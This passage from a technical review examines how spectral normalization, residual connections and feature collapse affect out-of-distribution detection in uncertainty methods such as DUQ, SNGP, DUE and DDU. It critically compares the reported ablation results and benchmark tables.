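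The experiments of Ober and colleagues don't depend on the disputed step. They fitted a small network with a Gaussian process output to 200 points in one dimension. The data fit settled near −100, as their result predicts, and the fitted function was jagged, with correlations close to 1 between all points. An ordinary network of the same design overfitted less. In estimating people's ages from photographs, doubling the batch size from 100 to 200 improved the training objective, the ELBO per image, from 1.03 to 1.43, but made the uncertainty much worse, lowering the test log-likelihood from −4.74 to −10.43. Ober and colleagues attribute much of deep kernel learning's practical success to the randomness of small batches, which limits overfitting. Averaging over many settings of the network's weights fixed the overfitting on the one-dimensional data, but it requires a forward pass for each setting.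 Wilson and colleagues accept that the marginal likelihood can overfit, and recommend care with the training procedure, for example training the network first and then freezing it.

The marginal likelihood is computed only on the training data, so none of this directly shows that unfamiliar inputs collapse onto familiar ones. A network that maps images of the same class to nearby features may well map other images there too, but this is a further assumption.

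The argument also doesn't apply directly to DUE. Ober and colleagues derived the $-N/2$ result for regression, and the determinant in DUE's ELBO involves the inducing points, not the training examples. These points are free parameters in feature space, so the network's weights don't affect the determinant. The weights do affect the rest of the ELBO, which improves when the model is less uncertain about its training inputs. The easiest way to reduce that uncertainty is to move the inputs' features close to the inducing points. With 50,000 images and ten inducing points, this is a good reason to expect collapse.

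### What happens with a million training points

Van Amersfoort and colleagues used inducing points in DUE instead of random features because they found that SNGP can lose its uncertainty away from the training data when the training set is large. They trained both models on a one-dimensional regression problem with two groups of training points and an empty region between them, from about −3 to 3. With 1,000 training points, SNGP was very uncertain in the empty region. With a million points from the same two groups, its uncertainty there was indistinguishable from that on the training data. DUE's uncertainty in the empty region was similar for both training set sizes.

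The cause is the finite number of waves. Each wave extends over the whole of feature space, so data in one region also provide information about its weight everywhere else. Once there are enough data to determine all the weights, the function is determined in the empty regions too. The two-wave example shows how this happens if the training examples vary slightly, with half at (1, 0.1) and half at (1, −0.1), and every $p$ at 0.9:

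| Training examples | Variance along (1, 0) | Variance along (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.53 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000011 | 0.0011 |

No training example is anywhere near (0, 1), yet the variance there almost disappears, because a million tiny components in that direction add up.

An exact Gaussian process retains its variance far from the training data much more reliably than one approximated with random features. In the exact process, the training data can reduce the variance at a new input by at most the sum of the squared kernel values divided by the noise variance. If a million training points are all at least 5 length scales away and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance falls by at most 0.0014 from its starting value of 1. With 1,024 random features, errors of about 0.03 keep the kernel values from falling to nearly zero. The same bound then rises to about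 100,000, which is too large to limit the reduction. With unlimited data, an exact process with an RBF kernel would also become certain everywhere, because its functions are so smooth that their values in one small region determine the rest, but this takes vastly more data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues could fit an exact Gaussian process only to the 1,000 points, so their experiment has no exact result for comparison at a million points.

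The weakness affects SNGP's probabilities more than its ranking of inputs. In the table above, the variance along (0, 1) is 48 times the variance along (1, 0) with 1,000 examples and 100 times with a million, so a detector that ranks inputs by variance would still work. But a variance of 0.0011 barely lowers the classifier's confidence under the mean-field formula.

The result also depends on how SNGP computes its precision matrix. Van Amersfoort and colleagues summed the contributions of all the training examples, as the Laplace formula requires. In their 2020 experiments, Liu and colleagues used a moving average over batches, which settles at the contribution of a typical batch and so doesn't grow with the size of the dataset. This keeps the uncertainty from vanishing, but the variance on familiar inputs also doesn't fall with more data, although epistemic uncertainty should. The 2022 version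 sums over all the examples by default, so its uncertainty can vanish.

An experiment in that 2022 paper comes closest to a reply. Liu and colleagues tested an exact Gaussian process, random features and inducing points on the same kind of one-dimensional problem. Random features reproduced the exact uncertainty apart from some periodic ripples. The inducing-point model did worse away from the data, where its predictions depended on the positions of the inducing points and did not return to the prior between the two groups or at the ends. Liu and colleagues say they aren't claiming that random features are better, and that newer versions of the inducing-point method may fix the fault. They discuss the shape of the uncertainty but not how it depends on the amount of data, so their discussion doesn't answer the criticism.

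## Experiments that remove or vary the constraint

Each of these methods changes both the feature extractor and the way the network scores an input, so a good overall result doesn't show that the constraint helped. To test that, researchers retrain the network without the constraint and compare the results. The comparison is fair only if everything else stays the same, and several published comparisons also change something else.

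### Two-dimensional problems

Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a small DUQ network on 1,000 points from the two-moons problem, in which the data form two crescents. The problem has only two input variables, so they could colour every point of the plane by the network's uncertainty. Without a gradient penalty, the network was certain even far from the data. A one-sided penalty didn't improve this, and regions of high certainty still extended beyond the crescents. With a two-sided penalty, the network was certain only on the crescents.

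They also replaced the penalty with a reversible feature extractor, which cannot give two inputs the same features. This worked well on the two moons dataset too, which supports the idea that feature collapse causes the problem. But on larger datasets they couldn't get both good accuracy and good uncertainty estimates from reversible networks, and they concluded that image models work partly because they reduce the dimension. This is a problem for the theory, because reversible networks come closest to meeting its conditions.

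In the cleanest of the toy comparisons, Liu and colleagues trained a 12-layer residual network that had a Gaussian process output layer, both with and without spectral normalization. In one of their problems, "two ovals", the classes are two long, flat clusters, and a third cluster is left out of training. Without spectral normalization, the network's uncertainty still depended strongly on distance from the decision boundary. With it, the uncertainty looked much like that of a Gaussian process fitted directly to the two coordinates. Both versions had residual connections, so those alone were not enough to produce this result.

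The toy experiments for DUE leave this question open. In the experiment with two round clouds, an unconstrained network squashed the plane onto a line, while a residual network with spectral normalization kept the grid of unrelated points spread out. On two moons, van Amersfoort and colleagues compared DUE with a Gaussian process on a plain fully connected network, whose predictions were certain far from the data. The plain network lacked both residual connections and spectral normalization, so either could account for the difference.

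These pictures show that collapse happens and that a constraint can prevent it under favourable conditions. DUE's toy network has a limit of 0.95, which satisfies the theorem for residual blocks, and it maps two input numbers to 128 features, so it doesn't have to discard information. The image networks have much looser limits and far fewer features than pixels. Distance in the plane also has an obvious meaning, unlike distance between pixel values.

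Methods are also easier to tune on a toy problem than on images. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that DUQ's plot for two moons looked right only with a small length scale, although the length scale had no effect on accuracy. The right setting is easy to see in a two-dimensional plot, but image space has 3,072 dimensions and can't be inspected this way. Rankings on toy problems don't reliably carry over to images either. The ensemble that failed on two moons was slightly better than DUQ at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from house numbers.

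### DUQ with and without the gradient penalty

DUQ's AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from SVHN house numbers was 0.861 without the penalty and 0.927 with a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.5$. The reported spreads were 0.032 and 0.013, so the gain is probably real. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that the penalty matters here because images within a class vary so much, which makes the network more likely to map them close together.

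A softmax network with the same architecture had an AUROC of 0.906. Switching to DUQ's output layer and loss function lowered it to 0.861, and adding the penalty raised it to 0.927. About two-thirds of the penalty's benefit therefore made up for the earlier drop, and the full method scored 0.021 higher than the softmax network.

The opposite happened on pictures of clothing, with handwritten digits as the OOD inputs. The softmax network scored 0.843 and DUQ without a penalty 0.948, so the output layer provided nearly all of the improvement. The penalty then had little effect at small weights and did harm at larger ones:

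| Penalty weight | AUROC against digits | AUROC against notMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.948 | 0.933 |
| 0.05 | 0.955 | 0.946 |
| 0.1 | 0.948 | 0.938 |
| 0.2 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| 0.3 | 0.941 | 0.944 |
| 0.5 | 0.932 | 0.946 |
| 1.0 | 0.934 | 0.945 |

Each figure is an average over five runs. The 0.007 gain at the best weight equals the standard deviation across runs at that weight. The evidence is stronger for the 0.016 loss at a weight of 0.5, the value that worked on CIFAR-10.

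The table also shows a problem with choosing the weight by performance on notMNIST. Weights of 0.05 and 0.5 tie at 0.946 on notMNIST, but one has the best score on digits in the table and the other has the worst. Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the weight this way, and they say that the best score on notMNIST coincides with the best score on digits.

### SNGP with each part removed

Liu and colleagues tested SNGP with both spectral normalization and the Gaussian process output layer, with each one alone, and with neither. This is a better design than DUQ's, because it shows whether normalization helps an ordinary output layer as well as a distance-aware one. They used a Wide ResNet for images and BERT for text, with ten runs of each version. The text data, CLINC, consist of requests to a chatbot in 150 categories, plus requests that fit none of them. The table gives the AUPR:

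| Training data | OOD inputs | Neither | Normalization only | Gaussian process only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.781 | 0.974 | 0.976 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.835 | 0.859 | 0.887 | 0.905 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.882 | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.746 | 0.801 |
| CLINC | Out-of-scope requests | 0.757 | 0.733 | 0.831 | 0.880 |

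Adding normalization to the Gaussian process improved the result in every row, by between 0.014 and 0.055. Adding it to an ordinary output layer made almost no difference for the networks trained on CIFAR-100 and lowered the AUPR on text. In the two CIFAR-100 rows, neither normalization nor the Gaussian process helped on its own, but the two together did. This pattern fits the theory that preserving distances is useful only if the output layer measures them.

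The 0.781 in the first row is probably misleading. Measured against it, normalization alone appears to add 0.193, and so does almost any other change. Mukhoti and colleagues found no such effect with the same architecture and pair of datasets. Softmax entropy had an AUROC of 0.944 without spectral normalization and 0.941 with it. If the SVHN house numbers are the inputs to detect, random guessing gives an AUPR of about 0.72, because the SVHN test set has 26,000 images and CIFAR-10's has 10,000. An AUPR of 0.781 would then be close to chance, which is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.944.

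The rest of the table is good evidence that spectral normalization helps SNGP, but weaker evidence that it helps by preserving distances. Detection improved in both the Wide ResNet and BERT, even though the constraint guarantees no lower bound in either network. Liu and colleagues changed the constraint and measured detection, but a direct test would also measure how much the features shrink distances in each version.

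### DUE and the change of architecture

The largest reported effect of the constraint comes from the DUE paper. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two deep kernel learning methods on CIFAR-10 and tested them on the house numbers. The first, GPDNN, is the earlier method on which DUE builds, and with the constraint added it is essentially DUE. The second, SV-DKL, places its inducing points on a grid to speed up the calculations. Without the constraint, the AUROC fell from 0.958 to 0.876 for GPDNN and from 0.959 to 0.498, no better than chance, for SV-DKL. They conclude that constraints on the feature extractor are "crucial" for this kind of model.

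The constrained versions used a Wide ResNet, while the unconstrained ones used a VGG-19, an older convolutional network without residual connections. The two networks differ in many other ways, and the Wide ResNet versions were about two percentage points more accurate. The comparison doesn't include a Wide ResNet with a Gaussian process but without spectral normalization, so it can't separate the effect of the constraint from that of the architecture.

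Other results suggest that the architecture matters a great deal. In the same paper, an ordinary softmax Wide ResNet without spectral normalization scored 0.932. DUE scored 0.026 higher, but it uses both spectral normalization and a Gaussian process, so the gain can't be attributed to normalization alone. Mukhoti and colleagues compared a plain Wide ResNet with a plain VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19, on the same datasets. Using softmax entropy as the score, the Wide ResNet had an AUROC of 0.944 and the VGG-16 had 0.858. The difference between these two unconstrained networks, 0.086, is slightly larger than the 0.082 between the two versions of GPDNN.

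The missing constraint cannot fully explain SV-DKL's result of 0.498, because GPDNN reached 0.876 with the same unconstrained architecture. Something about SV-DKL's output layer or its training must have contributed.

### DDU and residual connections

Mukhoti and colleagues trained Wide ResNets and VGG-16 networks with and without spectral normalization, whereas the DUE comparison did not vary it within each architecture. They averaged the results over 25 runs. The table gives the AUROC of the feature density. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs from ImageNet.

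| Training data | OOD inputs | Wide ResNet, without | Wide ResNet, with | VGG-16, without | VGG-16, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.961 | 0.979 | 0.893 | 0.896 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.909 | 0.913 | 0.866 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.906 | 0.911 | 0.868 | 0.866 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.757 | 0.760 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.781 | 0.831 | 0.743 | 0.741 |

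Spectral normalization had almost no effect on VGG-16, as the theory predicts for a network without residual connections. In the Wide ResNet, it raised the AUROC by 0.050 in one case, by 0.018 in another, and by 0.005 or less in the other three.

The paper's main text says that these results confirm the importance of the bi-Lipschitz constraint, but its appendix calls the effect of spectral normalization "minimal" and suggests that the network may be good at detection because of its residual connections. The appendix's interpretation fits the results better, but its argument for residual connections relies on the comparison between the Wide ResNet and VGG-16, which has the same weakness as the comparison in the DUE paper.

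The softmax scores of the same networks make this weakness clear. If the Wide ResNet's advantage came from better-preserved distances, it should be larger with density, which measures distance, than with softmax entropy, which does not. Without spectral normalization, the advantage was larger with softmax entropy in four of the five pairs. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, for example, the Wide ResNet was ahead by 0.069 with softmax entropy and by 0.044 with density. Only the pair of CIFAR-100 and house numbers fits the distance explanation, with gaps of 0.007 for softmax entropy and 0.119 for density. Most of the Wide ResNet's advantage therefore seems to come from its being a better network in general.

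Spectral normalization can also improve detection without improving the score that depends on distance, which the theory doesn't predict. In the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, it raised the AUROC of softmax entropy against the house numbers from 0.774 to 0.854, but the AUROC of the density stayed at 0.875.

Results on ImageNet support the distance explanation more. The OOD inputs were from ImageNet-O, a set of photographs that are hard to tell from ImageNet's own classes. Softmax entropy was at chance in every network, with AUROCs from 0.504 to 0.507. The density reached 0.594 in a ResNet-50 and 0.632 in a wider version of it, but only 0.517 in VGG-16. The ResNets therefore had an advantage over VGG-16 only in the density, which is the score that measures distance. Even 0.632 is poor detection, however, and because the VGG-16 lacked both residual connections and spectral normalization,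 the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

### Removing only the shortcuts

In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) tested residual connections by removing them from a network and keeping the rest of its architecture. They compared a version with no residual connections, one with the usual residual connections, and one that also had spectral normalization on its linear, convolutional and batch normalization layers. They used a ResNet-18 for handwritten digits and the CIFAR datasets, and a Wide ResNet for Camelyon, a set of microscope images of lymph-node tissue.

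They attached two kinds of output layer to these networks. One was DUE, so the experiment includes the version missing from the DUE paper, a residual network with a Gaussian process and no spectral normalization. The other was the Natural Posterior Network (NatPN), which estimates the density of the training data at an input's features. It multiplies the density by a constant to get a number $n$, which acts as a count of similar training examples, and predicts

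$$\frac{n_{\text{prior}}\,\chi_{\text{prior}} + n\,\chi}{n_{\text{prior}} + n}$$

Here $\chi$ is the network's own prediction, $\chi_{\text{prior}}$ is an even split over the classes, and $n_{\text{prior}}$ is the weight of that split. For example, with two classes and $n_{\text{prior}} = 1$, the network might predict 0.9 for the first class. If the input is familiar and $n = 99$, the output is 0.896, almost the same as the network's prediction. If the input is in an empty region and $n = 0.01$, the output is 0.504, which is nearly even odds.

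Charpentier and colleagues began with a toy problem in which two clusters differ only in their horizontal coordinate. Without residual connections, the network discarded the vertical coordinate. Residual connections alone prevented this. Adding spectral normalization with a limit of 1 had a further effect, but with larger limits the network behaved as if it had only residual connections. On images, the limits that performed best on validation data were 4 for DUE and 5 for NatPN. Limits this large may hardly affect the network, which would explain why the constraint makes so little difference.

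This toy result conflicts with the one for SNGP, in which a network with residual connections was still insensitive to distance from the data. Depth may explain the conflict, because shrinkage multiplies from block to block and the SNGP network had 12 layers while this one had 4. Neither paper tested this by varying the depth.

Among image models trained on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, the version with both residual connections and spectral normalization detected OOD inputs at least as well as the others. It gave no significant improvement on CIFAR-100 or Camelyon, and its effect also varied between OOD datasets. Charpentier and colleagues credit residual connections with most of the reduction in collapse. They present these comparisons only as graphs, so the size of the effects is uncertain. Removing residual connections can also make a network harder to train, which would lower its scores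 for reasons unrelated to distance.

### Reconstruction as an alternative

Another way to keep information in the features is to train the network to rebuild its input from them. Charpentier and colleagues attached a decoder to the feature extractor and added the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt images to the training loss.

A reconstruction loss did not prevent collapse even on the toy problem, where the network still reduced two dimensions to one. This is probably because the loss is computed only on training inputs. If a coordinate varies little in the training data, the network can drop it with little increase in the loss, although an unfamiliar input may have an extreme value for that coordinate.

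A stronger reconstruction term helped slightly with handwritten digits but not with CIFAR, where the reconstructed images lacked detail. The decoder also received the features before the final pooling layer, while the output layer received them after it. The network could therefore keep enough information for the decoder and still discard it before measuring density.

### Training schedules, pretraining and priors

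Charpentier and colleagues also varied parts of the method unrelated to the constraint, and some had large effects. By default, they first trained the feature extractor as an ordinary classifier and then trained it jointly with the output layer. With a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-100, NatPN's density had an average AUROC of 0.639 over five OOD datasets. When they instead froze the feature extractor in the second stage and trained only the output layer, the average was 0.535. Resetting the feature extractor's last layer before the second stage raised the average to 0.690 with joint training and 0.619 with the frozen extractor. All these choices had little effect on DUE.

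The averages overstate how well the detectors work, because one of the five datasets consists of house numbers with every pixel value multiplied by 255, which nearly any detector can spot. Without it, the jointly trained NatPN has an average AUROC of only 0.549. Its AUROC against photographs of faces was 0.289, far below chance, so the density was usually higher for faces than for CIFAR-100's own test images. A better feature extractor may not help much when the density estimate is this poor, which could partly explain why the constraint showed no benefit on CIFAR-100.

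Pretraining data mattered more. These are the average AUROCs for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, using density for NatPN and predictive entropy for DUE:

| Pretraining | NatPN | DUE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.858 | 0.800 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.769 | 0.817 |
| ImageNet | 0.891 | 0.902 |

ImageNet pretraining helped both methods, though a network already trained on many kinds of photographs has an advantage on test images that are meant to be unfamiliar. For NatPN, pretraining on CIFAR-100 gave worse results than no pretraining.

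Using separate learning rates for the feature extractor and the output layer also improved both methods. The paper's text and its table of settings give different rates, apparently with the values for NatPN and DUE swapped.

Changing the prior, by contrast, had little effect. Across five kernels, DUE's average AUROC stayed between 0.757 and 0.762 on CIFAR-100 and between 0.585 and 0.591 on Camelyon. Changing $n_{\text{prior}}$ in NatPN had no consistent effect. Strongly encouraging even predictions did reduce performance, and the drop was larger when the training labels contained little noise.

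### Coloured digits

The constraint, spectral normalization, made networks perform worse when the task was to classify altered inputs rather than detect them. Charpentier and colleagues trained networks on ordinary handwritten digits and tested them on coloured ones, made by copying each digit into three colour channels and setting one channel to zero. The shape stays the same, so a good classifier should still recognise the digit.

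The change of colour is large in pixel distance. If each channel contains the same digit $x$, removing one channel moves the image by $\|x\|$, and erasing the digit from all three moves it by $\sqrt{3}\,\|x\|$, so colouring a digit moves the image 58% as far as erasing it. A network that preserves distances has to represent this change in its features, although colour is irrelevant to the label. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that features irrelevant to the task can introduce spurious correlations.

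Colour here is like $x_2$ in the DUQ paper's example, where the training labels couldn't show whether an irrelevant variable was worth preserving. The experiment uses the coloured digits both as altered inputs that the network should classify correctly and as one of the OOD datasets that it should flag. A network that ignores colour will tend to do well on the first test and badly on the second, and one that preserves colour will tend to do the reverse.

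## Detectors applied to networks trained without the constraint

Distance-based detectors also run on ordinary networks. If a detector works as well on them as on distance-preserving networks, it doesn't need the constraint. When Mukhoti and colleagues removed spectral normalization from their Wide ResNets, the AUROC of DDU's density fell by at most 0.050. Most later studies start from an unconstrained network and look for a better way to score its features.

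### Neural collapse and feature collapse

Training usually continues after a network classifies every training example correctly, because the loss can still fall. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, describe four changes in the last layers during this phase, which they call neural collapse:

1. The features of each class gather at the class mean, so variation within classes disappears.
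2. The class means become equally long (measured from their overall mean) and spread out at equal angles, as far apart as possible. With ten classes, each angle is about 96 degrees.
3. The output layer's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as the class mean.
4. The classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

A common measure of the first change is the share of the features' variance that lies within classes:

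$$r = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W)}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_T)}$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance around the class means, $\Sigma_T$ is the covariance around the overall mean, and the trace (tr) adds up the variances of all the features. In the earlier two-feature example, the variances within each class are 1.5 and 0.25, and the class means at ±1.5 add another 2.25, so the share is 1.75/4 = 0.44. If training cut the within-class variances to a quarter of these values, the share would fall to 0.16. To measure the fourth change, researchers classify inputs by the nearest class mean and compute the accuracy. They can compute both measures at any layer.

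Neural collapse concerns training inputs of the same class, while feature collapse concerns OOD inputs that get the same features as familiar ones. Either can occur without the other. Suppose a network keeps only $x_1$ in the DUQ paper's example, where the label is the sign of $x_1$. Variance within classes is 0.36 of the total, so the classes have not collapsed. But the network gives (1, 1000) the same feature as (1, 0), which is complete feature collapse. Conversely, a network could map every training image of a class to a single point and still map unfamiliar images elsewhere.

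Complete neural collapse violates the bi-Lipschitz condition, which requires different images of the same class to have different features. An effective constraint should therefore delay neural collapse.

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that features can collapse on the training data without collapsing on test images, and that more collapse on the training data can accompany worse test performance. Detectors like DDU's fit a Gaussian to the training features. If those features have almost no variance, the Gaussian is so narrow that ordinary test images can look unfamiliar too.

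### Using an earlier layer

Later layers can't undo feature collapse, but an earlier layer may still separate inputs that the last one has merged. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, use this to avoid retraining the network. Their method has three steps:

1. They compute the within-class share and the nearest-mean accuracy at every layer. They take a share above 0.2 as a sign that a layer is still sensitive to its input, and high accuracy as a sign that it is smooth, so that similar inputs stay close together. Among the layers above 0.2, they choose the most accurate. If its share is very close to 0.2, they combine the layers just before and after the collapse.
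2. They compress the layer's output. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the chosen layer produces 131,072 numbers per image, too many for a full covariance matrix. They compute a separate covariance matrix for each channel and use a Tucker decomposition, a relative of principal component analysis, to keep the directions with the most variation.
3. They attach two models to the compressed features. One fits a Gaussian to each class, as in DDU, and detects OOD inputs. The other is a linear classifier with a Laplace approximation, which replaces the network's own predictions.

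Both models use features from the same forward pass, so this is still a single-pass method.

Jimenez and Katzfuss also measured how spectral normalization affects the features by training ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 3 and with no limit. With the limit, the within-class share stayed above 0.2 until the final layer. Without it, the share fell below 0.2 earlier, but some intermediate layers still had both a share above 0.2 and high accuracy. So spectral normalization changes the features even when the limit is too loose for the theorem to apply. However, the experiment measured only the spread of familiar images, not whether unfamiliar images stay apart from them.

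The within-class share is a weak measure of sensitivity. A layer that keeps only $x_1$ in the DUQ example would pass the test, with a share of 0.36 and almost perfect accuracy, although it ignores $x_2$. The compression step also raised the share in ResNet-50 from 0.28 to 0.50, even though compression can only remove information. It keeps the directions in which the training data vary most, so it may discard the one in which an unfamiliar image is unusual.

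For OOD detection, Jimenez and Katzfuss repeated DDU's test on Dirty-MNIST, with pictures of clothing as the OOD inputs. The table gives the AUROC of the density for detecting clothing, and of the softmax entropy for separating ambiguous digits from clear ones:

| Network | Clothing | Ambiguous digits |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalization | 0.99 | 0.84 |
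| ResNet-18, earlier layer | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| VGG-16 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16, earlier layer | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The first row is the control missing from the original DDU experiment. A plain ResNet-18 detects clothing as well as a spectrally normalized one, to two decimal places, so the near-perfect DDU result on this dataset is not evidence for the constraint. All three ResNets score 0.99, so we also can't tell from this test whether the earlier layer is better than spectral normalization. The VGG-16 result is more informative, because the earlier layer removed nearly all the errors in a network with neither residual connections nor spectral normalization. But the paper tests OOD detection only on this easy pair of datasets.

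The other comparison used a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with ten runs of each version. Calibration error was 0.023 for the plain network, 0.022 with spectral normalization and 0.005 with the earlier layer, while accuracy was 96.0%, 96.0% and 95.8%. The earlier-layer version also had a new output layer with a Laplace approximation, which could by itself explain the better calibration. All the test images were familiar, so the paper's claim to match or exceed constrained methods at OOD detection depends on the clothing test alone.

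### Pulling features towards class centres

If neural collapse harms detection, encouraging it should make detection worse. CenterLoss encourages collapse by penalising the distance between each input's features and its class centre during training. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) tested CenterLoss as part of GOEN, a detector that uses a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

GOEN combines features from two depths of the network, 128 from the second stage, which respond more to texture, and 512 from the fourth, which respond more to content. It compresses them to 512 numbers, scales the result to length 1 and computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. A small network then turns this distance, the similarity to the nearest class mean and the softmax entropy into a final score. Ray trained that small network on familiar images, random noise and 5,000 SVHN house numbers. The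 tests used the remaining 21,032 house numbers, 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and new noise images. These are the AUROCs:

| Version | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With CenterLoss | 0.916 | 0.896 | 0.998 | 0.937 |
| Without CenterLoss | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| With CenterLoss, fourth stage only | 0.899 | 0.897 | 0.986 | 0.927 |
| With CenterLoss, no house numbers in training | 0.922 | 0.891 | 1.000 | 0.938 |

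Each row is a single run. Removing CenterLoss raised the average AUROC by 0.012, which is too little to support the paper's subtitle, "Why CenterLoss Hurts OOD Detection and Multi-Scale Mahalanobis Wins". Ray repeated only the version with CenterLoss, and its average ranged from 0.921 to 0.945 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0085. If the other version varies as much, two single runs could easily differ by 0.012 by chance. CenterLoss did make the classes much more compact, tripling the ratio of the spread between classes to the spread within them from 2.5 to 7.5, but this changed the AUROC by only about as much as a change of random seed might.

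The evidence for multi-scale features is equally weak. Adding the second stage raised the average by 0.010 in one run, and detection of CIFAR-100 didn't improve. Ray also compares GOEN with other detectors, the best of which averaged 0.897. However, most of the post-hoc detectors ran on a classifier with 87.1% accuracy, while GOEN's network had 93.1%. GOEN's training also included house numbers, though this advantage seems not to have mattered. When Ray left them out, the score in the table rose from 0.937 to 0.938, which the paper's text describes as a decline.

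### Nearest neighbours and class weights

DDU and the Mahalanobis detector assume that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) avoids this assumption. Its detector stores the features of the training images, scaled to length 1. It scales a new input's features the same way, finds the $k$-th closest stored vector, and flags the input as unfamiliar if the distance to it exceeds a threshold. Using the $k$-th neighbour instead of the first makes the score less dependent on a single unusual training image.

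However, scaling to length 1 discards information. In the table at the beginning of the report, (1.5, 0) is a typical member of class A and (10, 0) is far from all the training data, but both become (1, 0). The detector can still identify (1.5, 40) as unfamiliar because it points in a very different direction.

Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, use neural collapse itself to detect unfamiliar inputs. If the features of a class gather at its mean and the mean points along the class's weight vector, then familiar inputs should lie along that vector, and unfamiliar ones have no reason to. For an input with predicted class $c$, their score is

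$$s(x) = \frac{w_c \cdot (h - \mu)}{\|h - \mu\|} + \alpha \|h\|_1$$

where $h$ is the input's features, $\mu$ is the mean of all training features and $\|h\|_1$ is the sum of the features' absolute values. A high score means familiar. The first term measures how well the features align with the class weights. The second rewards large features, because classes need room to spread out and unfamiliar inputs usually stay closer to the origin. Liu and Qin choose $\alpha$ by testing on random noise.

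This score doesn't measure distance from the training data. In the two-feature classifier with $\alpha = 0.01$, a typical member of class A at (1.5, 0) scores 1.02 and an input at (1.5, 40) scores 0.45, so the detector flags the second as unfamiliar. But an unfamiliar input at (10, 0) scores 1.10, which makes it look more familiar than the typical member. The method works only if unfamiliar inputs rarely score this high.

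Liu and Qin compared detectors on ordinary, already trained networks. ViT-B/16 and Swin v2 are transformers for images. Scale is a rival detector that rescales the network's internal activations and then computes its score from the logits. The table gives the AUROC averaged over several OOD datasets:

| Detector | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Swin v2, ImageNet |
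|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.922 | 0.826 | 0.914 | 0.759 |
| Scale | 0.860 | 0.903 | 0.941 | 0.767 |
| Liu and Qin's score | 0.905 | 0.886 | 0.936 | 0.810 |

Each column uses one network, so the differences within a column come from the scores. No score is best on all four networks. The nearest-neighbour score is best on the CIFAR-10 network and worst on the other three. This score discards the length of the feature vector. In a separate run on ResNet-50, adding the length raised the score's average from 0.824 to 0.864, which suggests that the length was useful.

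Results for the plain Mahalanobis distance vary even more. On three unconstrained networks, its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers was 0.939 (the residual network of Lee and colleagues), 0.666 (listed by Liu and Qin) and 0.607 (Ray). In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) also found large differences across 44 models with various architectures and kinds of pretraining. They trace the differences to the length of the feature vectors, which varies so much in some models that a Gaussian fits the features badly. Scaling the features to length 1 before fitting the Gaussians consistently improved detection. A poor result from an unconstrained network can therefore come from a badly fitting density model, even if the features contain the information needed.

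### Networks trained on one kind of image

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain varied photographs, but many practical classifiers are trained on only one kind of image, such as microscope slides. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that training on such data removes the directions in feature space that a network would need to detect a completely different kind of image. All the classes share the same overall appearance, so it doesn't help predict the label. Representing that appearance doesn't reduce the classification loss, and penalties on large weights discourage it.

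In a linear model, this argument is exact. Suppose an input is $x = ya + s$, where the label $y$ is 1 or −1, $a$ is a fixed direction, and $s$ is variation unrelated to the label. The features are $Ax$. Any part of $A$ that responds to directions perpendicular to $a$ adds to the weight penalty and can't improve the prediction, so training removes it. A new input that differs from a familiar one only in those directions then gets the same features. These directions play the same role as $x_2$ in the DUQ paper, and here the model ignores them because of weight decay.

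Real networks partly fit this description. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on eight datasets and measured the effective rank of its 2,048 features, which is roughly the number of directions that contain most of the variance. For six datasets, the effective rank was close to the number of classes. For example, it was 5.2 on slides of colon tissue with six training classes, and less than 1% of the variance was within classes.

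Low rank alone doesn't prevent detection, though. The colon, clothing and food networks had almost the same effective rank relative to their number of classes. Yet at the threshold that catches 95% of images from other domains, the Mahalanobis distance wrongly flagged 13% of familiar images for colon, 6% for clothing and 52% for food.

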